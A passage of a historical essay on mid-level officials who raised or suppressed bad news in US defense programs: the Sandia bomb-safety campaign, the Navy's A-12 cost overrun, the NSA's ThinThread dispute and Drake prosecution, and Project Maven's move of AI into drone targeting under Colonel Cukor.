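The end of the Cold War also made Cheney's decision easier. The same decision in the 1970s would have forced the Air Force to give up or rebuild a large part of its alert force. By 1990 the Soviet threat was fading, and the Air Force argued that it would soon withdraw its few remaining unmodified weapons. President George H. W. Bush took all strategic bombers off alert in September 1991. Without the campaign of 1988 to 1990, SRAM would probably have stayed on alert for about fifteen more months. If the government had acted on Fowler's letter in 1975,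 it would have avoided about fifteen years of risk.

New appointees may have mattered as much as the international situation. Watkins and Cheney both took office in 1989 and had no past decision about the missile to defend, whereas Cotter and Graves had taken Spray's briefing as criticism of a stockpile they were managing.

Peurifoy told Schlosser many times that he regretted not being braver. He had worked within the system and kept its secrets, even though he thought officials used secrecy to hide mistakes. His persistence did hurt him somewhat. He received a poor performance rating in 1989 and retired in 1991. Moe's zeal apparently displeased his firm's military clients, and he left the company.

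Peurifoy would have lost his clearance and his power over new weapons if he had resigned to campaign in public, so he was probably right to stay. His delay in finding an outside ally is harder to defend. Sandia's list of senior officials briefed at the laboratory includes no member of Congress before January 1988. Moe, who worked at the White House in the early 1970s, said nobody from Sandia brought him the problem then, though he would have passed it to his superiors. Cleared legislators and White House staff could lawfully have heard the briefing at any time after 1974. Glenn took the problem to a cabinet secretary within weeks of hearing the briefing.

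## How bad news was held back in the Navy's secret A-12 aircraft program, 1984–1991

On June 1, 1990, two companies told the Navy that they could not build its new stealth bomber, the A-12, on schedule or for the agreed price. Five weeks earlier, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had assured Congress that the program was in reasonable shape. Cost analysts had been warning of trouble for more than a year, but the program manager, a mid-level official, left the worst news out of his reports. At Sandia, by contrast, engineers had struggled to get bad news past their superiors.

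Most of what is known comes from an inquiry that Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett ordered in July 1990. Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led it and issued his findings, known as the Beach report, on November 28. The Department of Defense Inspector General considered the report accurate and quoted it at length in *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The inquiry was not fully independent, though. John Betti, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, put three of his own staff on Beach's team while his own conduct was also in question. One was Gary Christle, an analyst whose warning Betti had discounted. According to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026), Christle drafted the recommendations on cost control. Wayne Abba worked for Christle and admired him, so his account should also be read with care.

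### A difficult aircraft at a fixed price

In 1984 the deputy secretary of defense told the Navy to replace the A-6 Intruder, its aging carrier-based attack plane, by 1994. The replacement, the A-12, was a special access program from the beginning. On January 13, 1988, the Navy gave the development contract to McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, which were to deliver eight test aircraft and make the first flight in June 1990.

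The contract set a target price of $4.379 billion, including $398 million in profit, and a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The government and the companies would share extra costs up to the ceiling, and the companies would pay everything above it. This arrangement suits a product whose cost the builder can predict, but the A-12's cost was not predictable. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), the companies had too little experience with the composite materials needed for the radar-evading airframe. They allowed nine months to go from design to assembly, instead of the normal fourteen. They were also competing against each other to build an Air Force fighter, and a Pentagon analyst thought this made them reluctant to share technology.

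The contract also gave the companies a reason to hide an overrun. Each month the Navy reimbursed up to 80 percent of their allowable costs, but it had to reduce those payments if the official cost forecast rose above the ceiling. Auditors later found that the government had overpaid by about $227 million because the companies had not used an acceptable forecast.

### What the program manager knew

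Captain Lawrence Elberfeld had managed the program since June 1986. He had three advanced degrees and was supposed to stay until the first flight, so the usual complaint that managers rotate out too soon does not apply to him. Every quarter he reported the program's cost and schedule to Pentagon leaders.

His lead cost analyst, Debbie D'Angelo, studied the contractors' monthly reports, which used a method called earned value. *Readings in Program Control* explains that each piece of work has a budget, and the contractor gets credit for that amount when the work is done. Dividing the credit by the actual cost gives a cost performance index. If a contractor has spent $1 billion on work budgeted at $800 million, the index is 0.8. A simple forecast divides the total budget by the index, so the forecast for a job budgeted at $4 billion would be $5 billion.

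The forecast depends on which months the analyst counts. An index for the whole contract includes the early months, so it looks too good when performance is getting worse. According to a 2013 case study by David Christensen and Robin Boneck for the accountants' association IMA, D'Angelo's office put only the forecast from this index, the lowest one, in its official written estimates. Her supervisor told Beach's team that the practice gave the manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program."

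D'Angelo also gave Elberfeld higher estimates. In a July 1989 footnote to her official summary, she wrote that another version of the index put the cost about $200 million above the ceiling. Beach concluded from documents and testimony that by then Elberfeld knew, directly or through his business manager, that the written estimate was the lowest she could give. The table compares the warnings with what went to the Pentagon's leaders.

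| Date | Warning about the contract's final cost | What went up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1989 | D'Angelo: $4.575 billion, or about $5 billion at worst | Elberfeld's February report: $4.12 billion |
| Spring 1989 | D'Angelo: $200 million above the ceiling | Elberfeld's May report: $4.415 billion |
| July 1989 | D'Angelo: more than $200 million above the ceiling | Elberfeld's August report: the same figures as in May |
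| October 1989 | Pentagon comptroller's staff: $500 million above the ceiling | Nothing, because the comptroller withdrew the paper |
| March 1990 | Christle: at least $1 billion above the ceiling | Betti's April memorandum: some cost risk, no specific problem |

D'Angelo complained several times to her supervisor that Elberfeld was ignoring her estimates. As far as she could tell, her supervisor did nothing.

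### How secrecy kept reviewers out

On ordinary weapons programs, Christle's office in the Pentagon routinely checked the contractors' data, and Abba writes that it often spotted trouble before the military services reported it. The office had no access to the A-12 until March 1990 because the program was classified, even though Elberfeld was sending the monthly cost reports to the Office of the Secretary of Defense every quarter. The reports stayed there under special access rules, and the analysts best able to interpret them were not allowed to see them.

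Tom Hafer, a budget analyst for the Pentagon's comptroller, got limited access to the program. When he visited McDonnell Douglas in August 1989, he found that the company had finished less than half the tooling it needed to start production. He sent the program office about six pages of questions. The office cited the special access rules and refused to send written answers, so he had to read them on the premises without taking notes. D'Angelo showed him cost data but was under orders not to discuss it. By the IMA account, she nodded slightly when Hafer told her what he had concluded from it.

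Hafer's draft budget paper forecast an overrun of at least $500 million. Sources disagree about whether it forecast a delay of one year or two. Garrett and Betti both objected, and the comptroller withdrew the paper before it reached the deputy secretary. An analyst in the comptroller's office later said they had shelved it because "no one agreed with us."

The Pentagon's independent cost estimators had similar trouble. D'Angelo was under instructions to give one of them, Jo Ann Vines, only the official figures. When Vines asked whether other estimates existed, D'Angelo said yes, but Vines did not ask to see them and D'Angelo did not offer. In January 1990 members of the same group visited General Dynamics in Fort Worth, where security rules required them to hand their notes to the company before leaving. One set went missing, and the company then decided that it had contained nothing classified.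 The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned any rule that let a contractor take control of notes made by the people overseeing it.

Beach thought the existing controls could have revealed the problem if people had operated them properly. He had good evidence, because government contract administrators and auditors at the two plants had access and still failed to compare the companies' spending with their progress. But they were checking only one contract, while Christle's office could have compared the A-12 with other aircraft if secrecy had not denied it access.

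### Spring 1990

In December 1989, with the Soviet threat fading, Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, including the A-12. In January, Elberfeld and other Navy representatives assured the review's working group that development would finish below the ceiling. Betti's deputy, Donald Yockey, wanted his own check on costs and got Christle's office access to the data on March 26. One of its analysts read the data that day and called the contract a disaster. Christle compared the A-12 with earlier aircraft at the same stage, and by the next day he was reporting an overrun of at least $1 billion.

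Christle briefed Elberfeld's office at the end of March. D'Angelo, whose own analysis now agreed with his, was kept out of the meeting even though Christle had asked for her to be there. She believed Elberfeld had excluded her, which he denied. Navy acquisition officials found Christle's presentation "compelling" but noted that he was new to the program.

Betti heard the estimate on April 4 and had the same reservation. He told investigators that Christle was very knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" where the A-12 was concerned. Secrecy had kept Christle out of the program until the last moment, which then made him look inexperienced. Betti also thought the estimate was out of line with existing data, but he was comparing it with figures from the Navy and the contractors.

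On April 13 Betti telephoned the companies. McDonnell's side said costs would stay within the ceiling, although auditors later found that McDonnell had a forecast dated April 5 that put them above it. The head of General Dynamics told Beach's team that he had thought the contract might go $100 million to $300 million over, which the companies could absorb. It is unclear whether he told Betti this. Abba writes that he did, but according to the Beach report, he told Betti that he still expected to finish within the ceiling.

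Betti's memorandum to Cheney on April 17 passed on the companies' views and left out his own staff's estimate. Beach found Betti's conduct appropriate, but the inspector general concluded that Betti should have made the Navy or the companies show what was wrong with Christle's analysis. The inspector general's view is more convincing because Betti had three weeks to do this before Cheney testified and had already seen a similar warning from the comptroller's staff.

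On April 26 Cheney announced that he would continue the A-12 but cut the Navy's purchase from 858 aircraft to 620. He told the House Armed Services Committee that the program "appears to be reasonably well-handled at this point."

Cheney had heard about the problem. Christle's boss, John Christie, had told him on March 28 that costs might go a few hundred million dollars over the ceiling, and had mentioned the $1 billion figure on April 5. But nobody presented it as a reason to stop. Cheney's spokesman later said Cheney was constantly told that the problem was under control. A Los Angeles Times (1990) editorial blamed his uniformed subordinates for denying him the truth and called this a violation of civilian control of the military. That is only partly fair, since Betti, a civilian appointee, had the estimate and played it down.

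### From a private admission to cancellation

Elberfeld said the contractors first admitted on May 4 that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. But the Beach report says he told his superiors on May 10 that the contractors had acknowledged being "at or over ceiling" on April 25, the day before Cheney testified. Either way, Elberfeld now tried to pass the news up by recommending a candid briefing for Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief.

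Rear Admiral John Calvert, who was between Elberfeld and Cann in the chain of command, refused to take Cann a problem without a solution. He reportedly said Cann "may give me a solution I may not like." Calvert had Elberfeld cut his points to two pages, and someone then edited them down to one. Calvert later told Elberfeld not to bring the paper to a meeting with Cann about buying the first production aircraft. Elberfeld attended but didn't mention the overrun, because doing so would have gone against Calvert's wishes.

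On May 31 the Navy ordered six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies formally told the Navy that the first flight would be delayed, that they could not absorb the cost overrun, and that the aircraft would miss some of its performance requirements.

The contractors' need for more money did more than any analyst's warning to expose the problem. Representative Andy Ireland of Florida then asked the inspector general to investigate, and Garrett ordered Beach's inquiry. By December the program office expected the development contract to cost $7.5 billion, plus $0.9 billion in the government's own costs. The independent estimators put the total at $10.6 billion. The Navy objected that this estimate assumed the companies' efficiency would collapse abruptly.

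Betti resigned that month. On January 5, 1991, Garrett argued for a bailout, but Cheney refused because nobody could tell him how much more the aircraft would cost. The Navy terminated the contract two days later. The companies sued, and the two sides settled in 2014.

If Elberfeld's 1989 reports had included D'Angelo's higher estimates, Cheney might have changed or canceled the program a year earlier. That is uncertain, because Garrett still wanted to save the aircraft even when he knew about a much larger overrun. An honest briefing for Cann in May 1990 is more likely to have made a difference, at least by delaying the $1.2 billion order.

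### The case for the program office

Elberfeld did not choose the contract. The deputy secretary of defense had approved its fixed-price terms in January 1988, considering them a sensible way to divide the risk. The 1994 deadline also came from the deputy secretary's office. Elberfeld could not change the price alone, and he warned that renegotiating it would expose the Navy to legal liability.

Elberfeld also said he had other information suggesting the contractors would improve. He may have been sincere. Christensen (1994), in *Cost overrun optimism*, found that government and contractor forecasts were too optimistic throughout the contracts he examined, whichever service ran them. Secrecy therefore probably did not cause Elberfeld's optimism, but it removed people who might have corrected it. Beach still judged Elberfeld's forecasts "unreasonably optimistic and not supported by the facts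 available to him."

Beach accepted Elberfeld's claim that he had repeatedly and forcefully told his superiors about major challenges in the program. Calvert's behavior in May shows how at least one of them treated bad news. According to Abba, Garrett said that Elberfeld's immediate superiors had failed him by not looking beyond the interests of the program. The Beach report described an "abiding cultural problem" and recommended, among other things, rewarding managers who showed the full range of risk. A manager who volunteered a forecast of a $200 million overrun in 1989 would have endangered the Navy's most important aircraft, and probably his own career, over a prediction that might have proved wrong.

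This defense helps explain Elberfeld's choices, but it is weaker as a justification because he could have reported a range and said why he expected the lower end. That would have left the decision to Cheney, who was accountable for it.

Elberfeld had no authority to start, fund or cancel the A-12, but for much of 1989 he largely determined what those with that authority knew about its cost. D'Angelo understood the numbers at least as well as he did but could not get them past him. Hafer reached the comptroller but lost to higher-ranking opponents. Christle got as far as Cheney's briefings because Yockey and Christie sponsored him, and even then Betti did not believe him.

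The Navy forced one admiral, Richard Gentz, to retire, and it censured and reassigned Calvert and Elberfeld. The Los Angeles Times called the penalties among the most severe in recent history. Abba wrote in early 1991 that Elberfeld was still on the promotion list for admiral, but according to the IMA case, Garrett later denied the promotion. Christle received a medal, partly for his work on the A-12. According to congressional investigators, D'Angelo and Hafer received lower performance ratings. Hafer moved to missile programs, and D'Angelo left the Defense Department for a job in public health.

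## National Security Agency engineers and the ThinThread surveillance system, 1998–2011

In the late 1990s a small team at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, built a computer system called ThinThread to find useful messages in the growing traffic on digital networks. The agency's director, Air Force general Michael Hayden, preferred a much larger system called Trailblazer, which contractors would build. The team argued against his choice inside the agency, then to Congress, and then to the Pentagon's inspector general. Unlike the A-12 analysts, who had struggled to get their figures past the program manager, the ThinThread team reached outside reviewers, who largely agreed with them. Hayden still did not adopt ThinThread. The FBI later searched the team members' homes, and prosecutors charged one of their allies, Thomas Drake,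 under the Espionage Act.

### Two ways to handle too much data

Ed Loomis, a computer systems designer, had been working since 1996 on moving the agency's collection from analog to digital networks. His part of ThinThread captured packets, the small pieces of a message sent over the internet, and reassembled them. Bill Binney, a senior technical official, built the part that analyzed the reassembled messages. It used metadata, such as records of who had contacted whom, to map relationships between people. According to Computer Weekly, Binney fed the results back into the rules for what the system should collect next. *The Secret Sharer* (Mayer, 2011) describes how ThinThread sorted data as it arrived and discarded what it did not need, so the agency would have less to store and its analysts less to read.

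A system like this inevitably picks up some Americans' communications, so the team encrypted the data that identified them. An analyst could still see that an unnamed American was in touch with a foreign suspect, but the government would need a warrant to learn the name.

Hayden wanted a common system for the whole agency to take in, sort, store and retrieve signals. He called Trailblazer "more a venture capital fund than a single program" in a memoir quoted in *Did Hayden’s Flawed Decisions make America More Vulnerable?* (Eddington, 2017). The defense contractor SAIC won the contract to design a proof of concept. *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (McLaughlin, 2017) reports that some of Hayden's senior officials had come from SAIC, which Loomis considered an ethical problem. The first plan listed more than 1,000 priority items, and the project passed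 through three NSA divisions with different priorities, according to The Vindicator's *Report criticizes project's oversight*.

| | ThinThread | Trailblazer |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | A small team inside the NSA | Contractors |
| Traffic | Internet | Internet and telephone |
| Known money | About $3 million steered to it by a congressional staff member | At least $696 million from October 2001 to September 2005 |
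| Schedule | Prototype by 1999, trial at one site from November 2000 | Charter in March 2000, first operational use planned for fiscal year 2009 |
| Fate | Hayden stopped development in August 2001, and the agency reused parts without the encryption | The agency gave it up after one failed prototype |

The cost figures exaggerate ThinThread's advantage because they compare funding for a prototype with spending on Trailblazer, a system meant for the entire agency. Trailblazer's full cost is still secret, but the Associated Press's *Pentagon Releases Once-Secret Report In Drake Case* (2011) called Trailblazer a $1 billion project.

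### From the director's office to Congress

Diane Roark, a senior Republican staff member on the House intelligence committee, was the team's most important outside ally and helped it get the $3 million. Hayden resented this and wrote that several technicians had gone "outside the chain of command" to lobby her against decisions they had failed to change internally. In April 2000 he sent the workforce a message that Eddington interprets as a warning against taking such arguments to Congress. Hayden was responsible for the agency's budget and had some reason to object when subordinates tried to overturn his choices. But Roark's job was to oversee the agency, and according to Eddington she was the one asking for the briefings.

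Hayden ended ThinThread's development about three weeks before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress then directed the agency to deploy ThinThread more widely, in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2002, but Hayden did not do so, according to *State sanctioned secrecy* (Eddington, 2020). Roark had helped obtain money and a written instruction from Congress, but the official who had to carry out the instruction opposed it.

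After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without court orders. The agency used parts of ThinThread in this program but left out the encryption. Two intelligence officials said the agency's managers considered encryption unnecessary because Bush's order did not require the agency to protect identities, according to a 2006 *Baltimore Sun* article quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Twice Chose to Forgo Privacy Protections in Domestic Data Mining Programs* (2011).

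The engineers had given the agency a new capability but no longer controlled the conditions on its use. ThinThread's encryption was a separate step, and the search tools worked without it. Bob Peurifoy's safety devices at Sandia were harder to leave out because they were part of a bomb's arming circuit. Binney, Loomis and Kirk Wiebe, a senior analyst who had promoted the system inside the agency, retired at the end of October 2001.

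### Hayden's objections on scale and law

Hayden wrote that his best technical people found parts of ThinThread elegant but told him "it just wouldn't scale." The trial took place at Yakima, a satellite listening station in Washington State. By his account, the staff spent several months training the system on one target, but it then did little better than a person and flagged too many useless messages.

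Eddington, a former CIA analyst who sued for the records and openly sides with the team, quotes a more favorable account from the inspector general's audit. An analyst who used ThinThread after the trial began said it gave him intelligence he could not get before. Both accounts may be true, because a system can find valuable messages and still produce many false alarms.

The agency's own test staff evaluated ThinThread in March 2002, and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER And THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) includes their findings. They found no technical problem that would prevent deployment, but they thought the lack of documentation and skilled staff put it at serious risk. The system had no user manual or clear specifications, so nobody could determine whether it had succeeded or failed. Binney's team had therefore not built a system the agency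 could immediately install everywhere. But some of these gaps probably arose because Hayden had stopped development and the lead engineers had left four months before the test.

Hayden objected on legal grounds that ThinThread depended on collecting metadata broadly, including Americans'. He wrote that the agency's lawyers told the team no system could legally do what ThinThread was designed to do with American data. If collection itself was illegal, encrypting the data afterward would not fix it. The team replied that the system would let most traffic go by and hide Americans' identities in what it kept. According to Eddington, the NSA general counsel's office gave the auditors an account that contradicts Hayden's. The law also did not stop the agency from collecting Americans' data on a large scale, with less protection, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. Hayden would answer that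 the president had by then authorized it. According to The Week's *Deep State excerpt*, he has said he told his staff to do only what Bush had approved and "not one photon more."

Outsiders cannot test the most dramatic claim in the dispute, that ThinThread could have exposed the September 11 plot. Drake says the agency ran ThinThread on one of its databases after the attacks and found signs of the plot. Even if he is right, a plot is much easier to recognize in old data when you know it happened. The government has not released the full results of the Yakima trial or a complete comparison of the two systems. During Eddington's lawsuit, a judge declined to appoint an expert with a security clearance to review about 800 pages that were still classified, and Eddington settled in 2020.

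### The inspector general's audit

In September 2002, Binney, Loomis, Wiebe and Roark complained to the Pentagon inspector general's hotline. They alleged that Trailblazer was wasting money and that the NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs. Drake, a senior executive who had taken over what remained of ThinThread, became the auditors' key source, according to Eddington. (McLaughlin lists him among the people who complained.)

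The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004 and finished their report that December. According to POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*, they found that the agency was using resources inefficiently and "may be developing a less capable" system that would take longer and cost significantly more. Eddington, who has read the classified version, says they also judged ThinThread the better solution and recommended deploying it. Many of the people they interviewed asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation from managers.

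In July 2001, before anyone called the hotline, a study ordered by the House intelligence committee found Trailblazer poorly executed. The NSA's own inspector general found weak oversight of the contractors and overpayment for their work. These findings make the audit more credible, but they also make it harder to attribute Trailblazer's end to the ThinThread team. Trailblazer would probably have failed even without their complaint.

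The auditors could only recommend changes. Hayden disagreed with much of the report, saying that the world's leading experts in the field had confidence in the agency's approach. The NSA rejected two of the six recommendations and partly accepted the other four. One recommendation called for a team to assess Trailblazer's demonstration system before the program passed its next milestone. In August 2004 the agency said it was arranging the assessment. According to an internal NSA memo, the assessment had not begun when the final audit came out in December, and by February 2005 the agency had moved the milestone to late that fiscal year.

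### Searches, charges and a plea

Wiebe said the group had discussed going to the press, which he called "the nuclear option." Without telling the others, Drake became a source for Siobhan Gorman, a *Baltimore Sun* reporter who wrote about waste and mismanagement at the NSA.

In 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of the people behind the hotline complaint, including those who had used only official channels. The investigation apparently began with a different leak, to the *New York Times*, about Bush's warrantless surveillance. The complaint had helped make them suspects, but the searches do not prove that anyone meant to punish them for it, because investigators had an obvious reason to look at people who knew the technology and had objected to its use. John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, has alleged that officials in his own office helped the Justice Department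 identify Drake.

In April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten felony counts. He could have gone to prison for more than 30 years, according to PRI (2013). The Associated Press reported that the government accused him of giving a reporter highly classified documents, but the Espionage Act counts were for possessing defense information without authorization. Most of those counts concerned documents related to his help to the auditors, according to POGO.

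The case against Drake collapsed days before the trial in June 2011, when the government was unwilling to put classified material into evidence. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer, and the judge sentenced him to a year of probation and community service. No court decided whether he had been right about Trailblazer or whether going to a reporter was justified. He lost his government career and was working in an Apple store in 2017. The ThinThread team lost their security clearances, which shut them out of most work in their field.

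The law gave the engineers little protection. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set out how intelligence employees could take an urgent concern to an inspector general and Congress, but gave them no remedy if their agency retaliated. In October 2012, President Obama issued a directive barring such retaliation, including revoking a security clearance, and Congress passed similar protections in 2014.

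### The lawyers who would not certify

Lawyers at the Justice Department had more success in changing the President's Surveillance Program, a warrantless collection program for which the NSA had reused parts of ThinThread. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, and the attorney general certified each order as legal. Most of what the public knows about the dispute over that certification comes from former Deputy Attorney General James Comey's 2007 Senate testimony and a 2009 report by five inspectors general.

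As with the A-12, secrecy had kept out the people best placed to find a mistake. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, had written the early legal opinions alone, and the White House would not let the NSA's own lawyers read them. After Yoo left in 2003, Patrick Philbin, a deputy assistant attorney general, gained access to the program and found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe what the agency was doing. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, agreed, and the two men took the problem to Comey.

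In March 2004 Comey, acting for Attorney General John Ashcroft while Ashcroft was in the hospital, refused to certify the next order. On March 10 the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature, but he also refused. The next day Bush renewed the program anyway, with Gonzales signing in the attorney general's place.

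No law required the Justice Department's certification, so the lawyers could not stop the program by withholding it. Comey, Goldsmith, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several others then prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on March 12, and a week later he changed the program, in part by halting the bulk collection of internet metadata. In July the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance let the agency resume that collection with conditions.

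The lawyers got their changes within about ten days of refusing to certify, while the engineers spent years on ThinThread without getting the agency to deploy it. The lawyers also asked for less. They wanted a sound legal basis for each kind of collection, and once the court supplied one, the agency could again collect Americans' internet metadata in bulk, without ThinThread's encryption.

Rank explains much of the difference. Comey was the second-ranking official in his department, and Goldsmith held a post that required Senate confirmation, so both belonged to the political leadership. Philbin was the closest to a mid-level official, although he too was an appointee. He identified the legal problem, but he needed Goldsmith and Comey to act on it.

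The certification helped because it forced the White House to deal with the lawyers before a deadline. Once Bush had shown that he could do without it, the threat of resignations mattered more. In his memoir, Bush wrote that it reminded him of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the heads of the Justice Department resigned rather than carry out an order from President Nixon. Bush was running for reelection, and he could not have hidden the departure of the FBI director and much of the Justice Department's leadership. Binney, Loomis and Wiebe had also left their jobs over the surveillance, but few people outside the agency had heard of them.

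## A Marine colonel and Project Maven, 2017–2026

On April 26, 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work ordered a new team to bring artificial intelligence into the military's drone operations against the Islamic State. Drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to pick out people, vehicles and other objects. The effort, called Project Maven, produced the system that American commanders now use to find and choose targets. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it from day to day until late 2021. He started with a written order from the department's second-ranking official, unlike the ThinThread engineers at the NSA, who had worked against their own director.

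### What Work ordered and what Cukor proposed

In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the team to add algorithms to existing military systems in 90-day "sprints" and to report directly to him every month. The Pentagon's intelligence office supervised the team. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, one of that office's directors, headed the team, and Cukor served under him as its chief. *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017) reports that the team still needed Congress to approve a transfer of $70 million.

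Cukor had helped bring about the order. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), Cukor had the idea of using AI on drone video, and Work liked it and asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, which was enough to impress Work.

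But Work already wanted something similar. He worried that China was finding ways around American firepower, and he sometimes joined the Breakfast Club, a group of senior defense and intelligence officials who met to discuss how to stay ahead. He saw AI as a step toward autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in an interview with The Wire China. Cukor, who also attended the group, gave Work a first project small enough to try.

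Most of the public evidence about Maven comes from Manson, who published a book on it in March 2026. Her sources include more than 200 insiders and opponents, and she talked with Cukor every Friday for a year. She also quotes people who hated working for him. But the project's budget is secret and the Pentagon has long shielded Maven's records from public-records requests, so outsiders can check few of the details.

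### How Cukor got software into the field

The military services resisted the project, so the team went to people it already knew. One member had a relationship with a commander in Somalia, where American special operators were fighting the militant group al-Shabaab. In December 2017 the team installed algorithms at Somalia's Baledogle airfield. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Somalia also appealed to the team because a failure there would upset fewer people. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who led the integration work, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Starting there was a shrewd bureaucratic tactic, but it meant that the military first tried the software where outsiders were least likely to notice a mistake.

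The team also needed labeled images to train the software. The military had years of old drone video, but it was sitting in cupboards and did not work with current systems, so the team persuaded units to let it collect new footage. The services supplied volunteers to label the objects in it. The volunteers' work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team hired commercial labeling companies instead, with mixed results.

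Putting the software on military networks required cybersecurity safeguards and internal reviews, and members of the team said they cut corners where they could. Cukor told them not to break the law but was much less concerned about breaking policy. He had some justification, because Work wanted algorithms in use by the end of 2017 and ordinary approvals could have taken longer. But many protections exist only as policy. Carl Walske's limits on accidental nuclear detonations were policy, and so is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

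Cukor's most important choice was to deliver the software straight to the people who plan and carry out strikes. Maven belonged to an intelligence office, and intelligence staff would normally have used it to prepare reports for those planners and operators. Cukor thought this separation had served troops badly in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that he wanted one digital map on which an operator could click a dot, take its coordinates and strike. Some of his team objected.

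For several years the team avoided the word "targeting" even internally, although some of its founders told Manson they had always had targeting in mind. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, an official 2017 article, Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon. That was literally true, since people still selected the targets, but it left out where he hoped the project would go. Captain Elberfeld had kept bad news about the A-12 from the Pentagon's leaders, but Cukor does not seem to have misled Work, who wanted to go further than he did in public. The incomplete picture went to people outside the project, including employees of its best-known contractor.

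### Why operators switched the first algorithms off

The first algorithms worked badly. Some of the underlying models had been trained on ordinary photographs, including wedding pictures, and could recognize a bridal veil or a tiered cake. Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that, in drone video, the software labeled trees as people, rocks as buildings and a cloud as a school bus. It also assessed each frame separately, so the mark around an object flickered as the video played. The operators in Somalia found this distracting and disconnected the software.

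The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside the operators, in effect as free labor. This person encouraged them to try again and helped adjust the display. For example, an open box around a person was better than a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Skeptics on the team began to change their minds, though more than half of the detections were still wrong. The team had no good measure of how often human analysts made mistakes, so it struggled to show whether the software was better or worse.

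A correct detection could save a civilian or help kill one. In one case the software quickly spotted a farmer in a field that American forces were about to hit. People took about 40 seconds to notice him, though they still called off the strike in time. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed but could not identify who was in it, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The U.S. military rejected his claim.

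Shabibi's investigation, for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, also compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports its finding that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. The figures do not show that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But they are evidence against the claim that the software made strikes safer for civilians, at least in its first two years.

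### Google leaves and Palantir takes over

Cukor wanted Google to build both the algorithms and the map. DeepMind, Google's leading AI laboratory, did not respond, and Google Brain, another research group, was not interested. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the work. When other employees found out in 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter of protest and several engineers resigned, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

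The protesters' influence came from their value to Google. They had no place in the Pentagon's chain of command, and many had no part in the project. They got Google to leave Maven, but they did not stop the project. Google's algorithms kept running in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The startup Xnor.ai then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended the work. Microsoft and Amazon supplied algorithms instead. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

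One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, saying that better software would have prevented them. This claim is speculative, and the software's record at the time only modestly supports it.

After Google's decision, Cukor telephoned Palantir, a data analysis company whose software he had helped bring to Afghanistan in 2011, and flew out to pitch the map. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyze the data, not just display it. It then developed a prototype over about six months in competition with others. The prototype became the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence in one display. Several people told Manson that Palantir had been on its way out of the Defense Department before Maven, though others dispute this.

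Some people accused Cukor of favoring Palantir. Manson established that he spent hours at the company on Friday nights, and she thinks he always expected it to win. He advised its executives to seem less arrogant. Cukor firmly denies favoritism and never went to work for Palantir, and by Manson's account nobody ever upheld a complaint against him.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave a more dramatic account of the investigations in a March 2026 article, portraying Cukor as a brave colonel who suffered for taking on the Pentagon. AI Power Ranking's *Pentagon AI pioneer Drew Cukor faced years of investigations*, which summarizes the Palantir account, reports that Navy investigators searched Cukor's home. It also reports that the inspector general found in 2022 that Maven had followed federal contracting rules but had documented its monitoring poorly. Cukor still lost his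 chance of promotion, according to the summary. He retired and joined JPMorgan Chase.

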